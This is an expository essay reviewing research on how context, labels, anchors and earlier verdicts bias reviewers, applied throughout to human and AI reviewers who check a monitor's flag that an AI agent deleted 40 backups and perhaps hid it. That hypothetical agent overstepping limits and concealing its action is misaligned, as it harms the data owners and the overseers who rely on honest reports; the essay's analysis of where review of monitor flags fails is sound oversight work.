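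That comparison helps the critics. Height changes the odds that someone is male or female without settling it, and a caretaker's relationship to a child can likewise change the odds of abuse. The same writer argues more convincingly that the abuse statistics may themselves reflect bias. If investigators suspect boyfriends more readily, they will identify more of them as abusers, and the figures will seem to justify the suspicion.

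Another reason for caution is that the same information may be counted twice. The police and the court will also know who was looking after the child, so they may count that fact again if it has already tipped the pathologist toward "homicide". Yet a pathologist can't ignore the circumstances, because the injuries alone often don't show whether someone caused them deliberately. Context had a large effect in the experiment, but the experiment didn't establish how much of that effect was error.

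A follow-up study, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022), shows how heavily these professionals rely on circumstances. It gave 252 people involved in death investigation four cases of a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the case history and scene photographs suggested either suicide or homicide. Participants returned 153 final rulings of suicide and 25 of homicide when the context suggested suicide, and 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide when it suggested homicide.

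Much of this was surely reasonable. In one homicide version, police officers opened fire on a woman as she began to raise a gun, which is highly relevant context. Between 37 and 56 percent of the final answers were also missing, depending on the case and group, so the totals describe only the people who gave a final answer.

### Suspicion before contact

An interviewer who expects guilt can change the evidence as well as misread it. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003), 52 interrogators questioned 52 suspects about a mock theft that some of the suspects had committed. The researchers led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. Interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques, pressed harder for a confession and were more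 likely to judge the suspect guilty. The effect was strongest when the suspect was innocent.

Neutral observers then listened to recordings of the interviews and judged the suspects more defensive and somewhat more guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt. Hiding that expectation from the observers could not remove its influence, because it had already affected how the suspects answered. In the backup case, an investigator who asks the agent why it hid the deletion might similarly get an answer that looks evasive to everyone who reads it later.

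Part of the interrogators' behavior was defensible, because someone who learns that most suspects are guilty has reason to think the next one probably is too. But that doesn't justify putting more pressure on innocent suspects. The experiment's main weakness is that a mock theft carries none of the consequences of a real accusation. It also had only 52 interviews across four combinations of expectation and guilt, an average of 13 in each.

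Police officers on their way to a call have much less time to check what they have heard. Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019) describes a randomized experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. All heard a call about a possible trespasser and then met a man on a screen who matched the description. When the man quickly pulled out a cellphone, 28 percent of the officers who had heard only the original call shot him, according to the university's summary, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). An update that he "appeared to be holding a gun" raised this to 62 percent, and an update that he appeared to be talking on a cellphone lowered it to 6 percent.

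In signal detection terms, the severity update raised the false-alarm rate by 0.9 standard deviations and the leniency update lowered it by 1.0, so the two cues were about equally powerful. Officers also relaxed when the message gave them reason to, contrary to the theory Taylor had heard that they always err on the side of their own safety.

Reports of a gun are often valuable and officers would be reckless to ignore them, so some increase in shooting was unavoidable. These figures cover only men holding phones, and they don't show how many armed men the officers would have recognized in time after each message. A simulator also can't reproduce the danger of a real encounter. In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, a thesis that also used simulations, Forepaugh (2020) found that the threat the dispatcher described mattered more to officers' decisions than the suspect's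 race.

### When context improves accuracy

The cellphone message helped because it was true. Many of the other experiments could reveal only harm from context. In the Madrid study, every pair of prints matched and the story implied that they didn't. In the facial recognition experiment, all the candidates were innocent, so a suspicious label could lead to a false accusation but never a correct one. Such studies can't show whether reviewers would do better without context in ordinary work, where the context is often right.

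*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted tests twice, once with information about the patient and once without. The information improved accuracy overall, and no study found that it significantly reduced accuracy. In some cases, readers found more disease without raising more false alarms.

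Readiness to report disease can't fully explain this. Eleven of the studies used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for a positive result changes. A larger area under the curve means that readers are better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. Lowering the threshold alone moves a reader along the curve without changing the area.

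The benefit was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible information researchers had invented, perhaps because real notes contain more vague or irrelevant material. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a later review of 22 studies by Kehn Yapp and colleagues. Fifteen studies found better performance with a clinical history, six found no significant change and one found worse performance.

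Yapp and colleagues suggest that readers combine the history with the image to estimate how likely the disease is. If so, part of the improvement comes from the history, which the treating doctor already has. A radiologist could become more accurate by repeating what the doctor wrote on the request form, which would tell the doctor nothing new.

Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, devised a fairer comparison. In their example, readers interpreted breast ultrasounds with or without seeing an earlier mammogram. When the ultrasound readings were judged on their own, those made with the mammogram were more accurate, and the area under their ROC curve was 4.6 percent larger. The researchers then combined each ultrasound reading with the mammogram result, as a doctor would when making a diagnosis, and the difference became much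 smaller.

This second comparison matters more when the reviewer reports to a later decision-maker. An AI judge or human reviewer who sees the monitor's label may be right more often, yet add little information beyond the label. The simpler comparison is more useful when the reviewer makes the final decision, because it measures whether the verdict is right.

Context has also helped reviewers in forensic medicine. *Importance of Crime Scene Visits by a Forensic Medicine Expert* gave experts the autopsy findings and early police information from a death, and 30 percent identified the correct cause. After they received further information from a visit to the scene and interviews with witnesses, 56 percent did. Some answers might have improved on a second attempt anyway, and one well-chosen case is weak evidence about cases in which witnesses are mistaken. But this context contained facts about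 how the person died, which a criminal record or a referral note expressing worry would not.

### Ambiguity, timing and trust

Context changes more verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, an emotional story made students more likely to call two fingerprints a match, but only when the prints were unclear. Stewart and Kukucka list similar findings that case information influenced practitioners' judgments more when fingerprints were difficult, bite marks were distorted or incomplete, or lie-detector charts were inconclusive.

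A label can change more verdicts in unclear cases even if it doesn't bias reviewers more in those cases. Suppose a label always multiplies a reviewer's estimate of the odds of guilt by four. A reviewer who would have put the probability at 40 percent now puts it at 73 percent, and the verdict flips. One who would have said 1 percent now says 4 percent and still clears the case. The label changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, but only the unclear case was close enough to the threshold for the verdict to change. Even a perfectly rational reviewer would change more verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous.

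Clear evidence therefore gives reviewers some protection against being swayed by what they are told, though a strong enough story can overcome it. The examiners in the Madrid study had originally considered the prints clear and definite matches. Reviewers of the backup deletion are much easier to sway, because the transcript fits both sabotage and tidying up, and a label could easily determine which they choose.

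It is less certain that an early label has more influence than a late one. Langer and Abelson describe a 1970 study in which Huguenard, Sager and Ferguson led interviewers in simulated job interviews to expect a warm or a cold candidate. The expectation affected the ratings, but the length of the interview (10, 20 or 30 minutes) did not. Langer and Abelson conclude that more time with a person does not readily override a label. However, a longer interview could narrow the gap between the ratings of "warm" and "cold" candidates without changing the average rating.

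The gunshot experiment by Dror, Wolf and colleagues varied the order directly. Adding up the final rulings in all four cases gives these totals:

| Order of information | Suicide | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide context, then autopsy | 59 | 20 |
| Autopsy, then suicide context | 94 | 5 |
| Homicide context, then autopsy | 4 | 82 |
| Autopsy, then homicide context | 6 | 99 |

The suicide context had more influence when it came last. Participants who saw the autopsy photographs before reading the suicide history initially gave 66 rulings of homicide and 18 of suicide, but largely reversed themselves after reading it. With the homicide context, order made little difference to the balance of rulings. These comparisons are rough because many answers were missing, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the information seen first has the most influence.

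An early expectation is probably most damaging when the reviewer still has evidence to gather. The interrogators who expected guilt asked different questions and got different answers, whereas everyone in the gunshot experiment saw the same photographs. Reviewers who see the evidence first can also record an initial ruling, which shows how far the context later moves them. The totals don't capture this benefit. Some forensic laboratories use this idea in a procedure called sequential unmasking.

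Professional experience protects against bias less than many experts assume. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. Yet in a 2017 survey described in For the Defense, 71 percent of forensic scientists saw cognitive bias as a problem for forensic science as a whole, 52 percent saw it as one in their own discipline, and only 26 percent thought it could affect them personally.

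A trusted source ought to increase the effect, and the results are consistent with this. The Madrid story came from a colleague and concerned a mistake the FBI had acknowledged, while the updates in Taylor's experiment came from a police dispatcher, whom officers normally rely on. But neither experiment tested the same message from a less trusted source. An anonymous note about the Madrid case might have swayed a fingerprint examiner just as much, because the claim itself was so alarming.

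## Human reviewers shown an earlier verdict

A case usually already has a verdict when it reaches its second or third reviewer. The human reviewer of the backup deletion sees the filter's "likely violation", and the appeal reviewer sees the human reviewer's ruling. An earlier verdict answers the same question facing the new reviewer, who can simply adopt it. It may also be good evidence, if whoever gave it was competent and read the case independently.

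### Papers rejected elsewhere

Academic papers often go through peer review more than once, because researchers commonly submit a rejected paper to another journal or conference. Several computer science conferences have asked authors to declare earlier rejections, partly to save reviewers from repeating each other's work. In 2020, IJCAI, a large AI conference, required authors to put the earlier reviews before the paper in the submission file.

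*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether news of a rejection lowers a paper's scores. The researchers recruited mainly master's and PhD students from five leading US universities, promising that those who wrote good reviews could join the reviewer pool of ICML, a top machine learning conference. The participants did not know they were also in an experiment. Each reviewed one of 19 papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted. The first page had a short checklist with an item about whether the authors had submitted their code. For half the participants, chosen at random, the checklist also stated that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper.

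The researchers analyzed 133 reviews. Participants who saw the rejection notice gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30) and were just as confident in them. They also gave lower ratings for quality, clarity and significance, with the largest drop in quality, at 0.46 points on a five-point scale. The notice may have led reviewers to find more faults, or they may have settled on a lower overall score and lowered the other ratings to match.

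The reviewers may have been right to lower their scores. Suppose a conference accepts half the papers that deserve it and 15 percent of the rest. It then rejects undeserving papers 1.7 times as often as deserving ones. A reviewer who thought a paper had a 40 percent chance of deserving acceptance should lower that to 28 percent after learning that it was rejected. The experiment had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so it can't show whether the reviewers lowered their scores too far. But if the people who make the final decision also know about the rejection, they may count it a second time.

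Stelmakh and colleagues describe the effect as small but point out that small differences in score decide whether many papers are accepted. At ICML in 2012, papers averaging 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. The gap between those averages is 11 percent of the scale's range. If every reviewer of a paper saw the rejection notice, its average would fall by nearly as much, about 9 percent of the ten-point scale. The comparison is rough because the higher-scoring papers in 2012 were presumably also better.

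The participants were novices, and only 48 of the 133 had reviewed before. But an earlier experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), which Stelmakh and colleagues summarize, suggests that senior researchers also care about other reviewers' opinions. Faculty members at US medical schools scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Forty-seven percent changed their own scores, and all but one of the changes were toward the scores they had seen. Grant reviewers are supposed to reach a consensus, though, so some may have compromised without changing their minds about the application.

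### The partner's view in an audit

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Junior staff do much of the checking and record the evidence and their conclusions in documents called working papers. Someone more senior reviews each paper. Typically a manager does this first, and then the partner responsible for the firm's final opinion reviews the work again. Each reviewer therefore sees the evidence together with a colleague's conclusion about it.

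Subordinates may also learn a partner's opinion before they have weighed the evidence themselves, if the partner reviews their work while it is still going on. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was a going concern, meaning that it was likely to stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterward. The auditors who learned it first rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were also closer to it.

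This result is harder to excuse than the lower scores in peer review. An experienced partner's opinion is evidence about the company, but its weight shouldn't depend on when an auditor hears it. Since the two groups ended up with the same information and reached different judgments, at least one of them must have weighed it wrongly. A wish to please the partner doesn't fully explain the difference, because both groups knew the partner's view when they made their final judgments. However, the auditors who learned it late may have felt bound by what they had already concluded, so the difference could partly reflect their stubbornness and not just distortion among those who learned it early.

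The partner then receives a file full of evidence that seems to support the partner's own opinion. To interpret it correctly, the partner would have to allow for that opinion's influence on whoever prepared the file. In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect learning the supervisor's view earlier to increase that agreement. A partner who also overlooks this effect of timing will take the file as stronger support than it is.

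People can distort evidence in this way without a superior to please. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that auditors and salespeople both interpreted new information as favoring the option they already leaned toward, though auditors did so less. An earlier verdict may sway reviewers by giving them that initial leaning. Making participants accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. Telling the reviewer of the backup deletion that a senior colleague will check the verdict might therefore do little to make them read the transcript more even-handedly.

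Superiors can also misjudge their subordinates' work, particularly when they know how it turned out. *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* examined how public accountants and other professionals rated subordinates who had followed their superior's guidance, so the result, good or bad, did not reflect on their performance. The accountants showed significantly more hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The two groups did not differ in how much a subordinate's reputation swayed them.

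Reviewers can treat a known outcome as a verdict on the decision that led to it. If the company's database fails a week after the cleanup and an engineer needs one of the 40 deleted backups, the deletion will look more reckless than it did before the failure. Yet the transcript is the same, and the agent could not have known the database would fail. The outcome shows that the backups mattered, which is relevant to the damage but much less relevant to whether the agent meant harm.

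### Sentencing demands

In German criminal trials, the prosecution and the defense each recommend a sentence before the judge decides. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, which is a little over a third of the difference between the demands. The proportion was about the same in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which subjects guessed at a fact most of them did not know.

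*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the same three researchers, tested demands that were even more obviously worthless. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told the participants, who were legal professionals, that the number was random. In the third, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice. The sentences moved toward the demand in all three studies.

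*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined these results with others, covering 29 studies and 8,549 participants. It measured anchoring with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (not the sensitivity measure d′). The three studies above had values of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, so there is no sign that knowing a number is random protects people from it. But the studies had only 42, 39 and 52 participants. In the second, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.4, so the warning could have helped a good deal.

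Some of the experiments in the meta-analysis compared people who saw a number with people who saw none. Others compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one. The average effects were as follows:

| | Number or none | High or low number |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All results, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
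| Irrelevant numbers | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Numbers from a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Clearly relevant numbers | 0.59 | 0.65 |

An effect of 0.58 means that the average person who saw a number gave an answer further in its direction than about 72 percent of those who saw none. This falls to about 66 percent after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. The correction adds hypothetical small studies with weak effects where such studies seem to be missing, 14 in each column here. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods work poorly when the true effects vary a lot from study to study, as they probably do here. The corrected figures are therefore rough, but selective publication alone is unlikely to explain the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, also found a large effect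 that survived correction. The effect was weaker or absent when a number was merely nearby and people didn't have to compare anything with it.

Legal professionals did slightly better than laypeople in both columns, but the differences were not statistically significant. Irrelevant numbers had almost as much influence as relevant ones, with effects differing by only 0.07 in the first column. This is worrying because a sensible judge would give weight to awards in similar past cases and none to an award on a television court show. The 0.65 for relevant numbers in the second column comes from only two results, so it is very weak evidence.

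Psychologists disagree about what an anchor changes. On one account, considering a number brings to mind facts that would make it correct, so people see the case itself differently. On the other, people see the case the same way but use the response scale differently, so "three years" begins to seem like a moderate sentence. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors neither account overall. They cite a study by Chapman and Bornstein that fits the second account. Jurors awarded more money to plaintiffs who demanded more, but did not think those plaintiffs had been harmed any more badly.

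If seeing the monitor's severity grade of 3 only changes how reviewers use the scale, their own severity ratings will be unreliable, but their view of what the agent did will stay intact. In that case, asking them a factual question, such as whether the agent had permission, would be safer than asking for another rating. If seeing the 3 makes them look for evidence of serious harm, their answers to the factual question could shift too. All of these experiments measured numerical answers, such as months or dollars, so they are better evidence about severity grades than about a choice between "violation" and "no violation".

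Reviewers may also see two conflicting recommendations, as the appeal reviewer does when the engineer's team replies to the original verdict. *Combined anchoring* (2021) gave 475 German law students sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defense. Both recommendations influenced the students' sentences, and their order made no difference. The data best fit the explanation that some students followed the prosecution and others the defense, rather than each student settling between the two. If appeal reviewers behave the same way, adding the team's reply could make verdicts fairer on average, but each verdict would still depend on which reviewer got the case.

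### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, often instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when there is good reason to think it more accurate than one's own judgment. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype one already holds.

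Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. In two studies, they found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the human expert. The prediction may still have influenced participants in both cases.

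The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference. A further study with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to such bias because of a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which officials had relied on an algorithm.

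Selective adherence would let reviewers introduce a bias that the automated system does not have. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 100 innocent people in each of two groups. If reviewers uphold 30 of the flags in one group and 20 in the other, the whole disparity comes from the reviewers, and an audit of the detector alone would miss it.

A machine's stated confidence can also affect what people see. In a second part of their facial recognition experiment, Stewart and Kukucka attached random confidence scores to the candidate faces, and participants rated the face with the high score as looking most like the robber. Even a genuine score would have been irrelevant to the task, which was to judge how similar the faces looked.

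The most direct recent comparison of human and machine advice comes from the military. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random. The table shows how often participants changed their answers:

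| Recommendation from | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| A human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| An extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| An adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The overall rates in the same article's summary statistics are about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, so the comparisons are more dependable than the rates themselves. People changed their answers slightly more often for the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group. The cadets responded to the adviser's testing, as a careful reviewer should, but this sample of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

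In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by checking the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's recommendation was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and these participants could not know that the advice was random too. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools.

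Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure seems inflated. It comes from 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The article counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so someone who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often people actually reject correct advice.

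The teacher and aircraft experiments give little reason to think that "the filter found a likely violation" will sway a reviewer more than "a colleague found a likely violation". The reviewer's own skill and the source's reputation probably matter more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance on automated advice, and that having to answer to other people reduces it. The auditors whose distortion did not shrink under accountability are an exception, perhaps because auditors expect someone to review their work anyway.

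Accurate systems make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This may be less harmful than it sounds, because such experiments measure how people respond when the aid is wrong, and a more accurate aid is wrong less often. Suppose one monitor is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers accept half of its mistakes, while another is wrong in 1 percent and reviewers accept 90 percent of its mistakes. Reviewers would let through 5 mistakes per 100 cases with the first monitor and about 1 with the second.

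## Referral notes and appeals in working institutions

Most people in the experiments described so far knew that their answers would not kill a patient or send a defendant to prison. Records from hospitals, police dispatch centers and appeal bodies show what reviewers do when the cases are real, but these records rarely contain a known right answer, and nobody attached the notes and verdicts to cases at random. Researchers can partly overcome the lack of random assignment with natural experiments, in which chance or circumstance gives similar cases different context.

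### Heart failure in the triage note

In emergency departments, a triage nurse records a short reason for the visit before a doctor sees the patient. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities by patients who had already been diagnosed with congestive heart failure and arrived short of breath. In 4.1 percent of visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath.

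Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patient's age, earlier clots, heart rate, recent surgery and other signs of risk:

| | Note names heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
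| Doctor orders the usual blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested more often for the condition mentioned in the note and about a third less often for the alternative. This could be good care if nurses mentioned heart failure mainly when it was the cause. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been in the hospital for it more often in the past year than other patients, and fewer of them had a racing heart or a history of clots. Ly and colleagues accept that the mention "likely does not appear at random".

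The last row is their main reply. If a note naming heart failure had been a good sign that the patient didn't have a clot, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have one, but the rates were nearly the same in both groups. The 95 percent confidence interval allows for a true rate about a fifth lower when the note named heart failure, but even that would be a smaller drop than the one in testing. The emergency department caught about 21 percent of the embolisms that were eventually diagnosed when the note didn't name heart failure, and about 7 percent when it did.

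That 7 percent is based on very few patients. About 4,400 notes named heart failure, and doctors found an embolism during the visit in about two of those patients, compared with about eleven expected from the rate among other patients. Some of the clots diagnosed within 30 days may also have formed after the visit, in which case the doctor didn't miss them. The doctor may also have been influenced by the patient rather than the note, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out, though the misleading context would then be the patient's own theory.

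They suggest giving doctors the patient's signs and symptoms rather than a diagnosis, which in the backup case would mean the label "unrequested deletion".

### Call-takers who expect the worst

Callers to 911, the US emergency number, reach call-takers almost at random. *Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) used this to study 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch center in southeast Michigan. Some call-takers were more likely than others to classify the same type of call as high priority, which Gillooly calls alarmism. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), there were 31 call-takers, and the caller's problem, the season, the neighborhood or the responding police agency did not predict how alarmist the call-taker would be.

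Gillooly's method, known as instrumental variables, uses only the differences in labeling that come from which call-taker answered. Suppose a calm call-taker marks 20 of 100 calls as high priority and an alarmist colleague marks 30 of 100 similar calls. If officers at the scene then classify 10 of the first hundred as high priority and 14 of the second, the 10 extra labels produced 4 extra classifications, so each label raised the chance of a high-priority classification by 40 percentage points. Gillooly's estimate was about 42 points, and the effect was strongest for mental health calls.

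The estimate applies only to calls whose label depended on who answered. Every call-taker would presumably give high priority to a report of a stabbing, so the calls in the estimate were probably more ambiguous. The experiments also suggest that context changes the most verdicts in ambiguous cases. The officers may have been behaving sensibly, since a high-priority label is normally good evidence of danger and they could hardly have known that in this case it reflected the call-taker's temperament. The same label from a calm call-taker would have deserved more weight.

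The priority label may not account for the whole effect. In an article on the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates, Gillooly divides a call-taker's work into extracting information from the caller, interpreting it and classifying it. Alarmist call-takers may also ask different questions and pass on more frightening details, in which case the 42 points would include the effect of those details. Officers who arrive expecting danger may also make a confused person more agitated, making the situation urgent, much as interrogators who expected guilt made suspects more defensive.

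Gillooly studied real calls, while Taylor used a simulator, but Gillooly's records don't show which calls deserved high priority. The study also doesn't show whether alarmist call-takers lead officers to use more force, which the Council on Criminal Justice lists as a question for further research. The Council also points out that call-takers who habitually underrate calls could leave officers unprepared.

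### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova describe a software fault that gave reviewers misleading context. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. A case carried the label "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was high enough. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case without an investigation.

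The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some records as zeros. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with the workers' decisions in a study of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers used the tool. After it arrived, the share of reports they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label. The overall share stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the office investigated as many reports as it could handle.

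The hotline workers were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help, although the investigators knew the hotline had thought a visit worthwhile, which may have influenced them.

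The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake. So they overrode the label in 43 percent of the cases where it was wrong, but also in up to 34 percent of those where it was right. Below the top of the scale, they investigated cases scored too high about as often as correctly scored ones. The study is therefore less reassuring about false alarms than about misses, and a needless investigation can harm a family.

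The researchers think the workers caught so many errors because they could still see the correct information in the original records. A family whose long history the tool had read as blank would look worrying to anyone who checked those records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. The human reviewer of the backup deletion has a similar safeguard when reading the full transcript, but not when reading only the filter's summary.

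In this study, the "right answer" was the score the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction about the child. The researchers also mention an earlier study of Maryland courts, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offenses. Reviewers in different institutions seem to resist different kinds of error, perhaps because they worry about different consequences.

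### Deferential and fresh review

A hotline worker can treat a score as one clue among many, but an appeal reviewer sees a complete decision and usually has a rule about how much weight to give it. In fresh (de novo) review, the reviewer decides the question as if nobody had decided it before. In deferential review, the reviewer reverses only if the earlier decision was clearly wrong or unreasonable, which in signal detection terms is a stricter criterion for reversal.

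US appeal courts use both standards, often in the same case. They decide questions of law afresh but generally leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless these are clearly mistaken, because the trial judge heard the witnesses and the appeal judges have only the written record. Deferring even to a somewhat biased judge can make sense when that judge knows much more about the case. That reasoning is weaker for the backup deletion, because the appeal reviewer can read the same transcript as the first reviewer.

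In the year to September 30, 2025, federal appeals courts reversed the decision in 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's official source. The rate was 11.5 percent in private civil cases and 4.7 percent in prisoners' petitions against parties other than the federal government. These figures count partly reversed decisions as affirmed, so the share of appeals that had some success is higher.

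The reversal rate in criminal cases was 7.5 percent, but unusual results from the court for the District of Columbia raised this figure. That court reversed 153 of 176 criminal judgments, probably because the president had pardoned the Capitol rioters while many of their appeals were pending. In the rest of the country the rate was 5.4 percent.

Legal scholars have proposed psychological explanations for this affirmance effect. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. Because affirming leaves a judgment in place, an appeal judge may feel less responsible for an unjust affirmance than for an unjust reversal. Both biases are plausible, but a low reversal rate isn't good evidence for them. Trial judges may be right most of the time, and appeal judges must by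 law defer to them on many questions. The rate also depends on which losing parties appeal.

### What reversal rates leave out

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Under one system, every denial automatically goes to a reviewer who decides the claim from scratch. Under another, appealing is slow and expensive, so only 120 people appeal, most of them with good cases, and the reviewer tends to defer to the original decision.

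| | Automatic appeal, fresh review | Costly appeal, deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials appealed | 200 | 100 |
| Right denials appealed | 800 | 20 |
| Wrong denials reversed | 160 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| Right denials reversed | 40 (5%) | 0 (1%, rounded down) |
| Reversal rate | 20% | 33% |

The deferential reviewer catches wrong denials half as often but has the higher reversal rate. Someone who saw only the last row would probably think the second system was the tougher check on the insurer, even though it leaves 160 wrong denials in place, compared with 40 under the first.

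George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the civil cases that reach trial are mostly the close ones, because both sides save money by settling when they can see who is going to win. The share that plaintiffs win is therefore a poor measure of how many claims are good or how demanding the law is. Similarly, if reviewers of appeals become more deferential to the original decisions, people with middling cases may stop appealing, and the reversal rate might hardly change.

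A prisoner with many years left to serve may have little to lose from a weak appeal, while a company paying its own lawyers has more reason to drop one. This difference could partly explain why appeal courts reverse private civil judgments more than twice as often as decisions on petitions from such prisoners. *Litigant Status and Trial Court Appeal Mobilization* (2015) notes that scholars have long studied how a litigant's status affects the chance of winning, but have paid much less attention to how it affects the decision to appeal.

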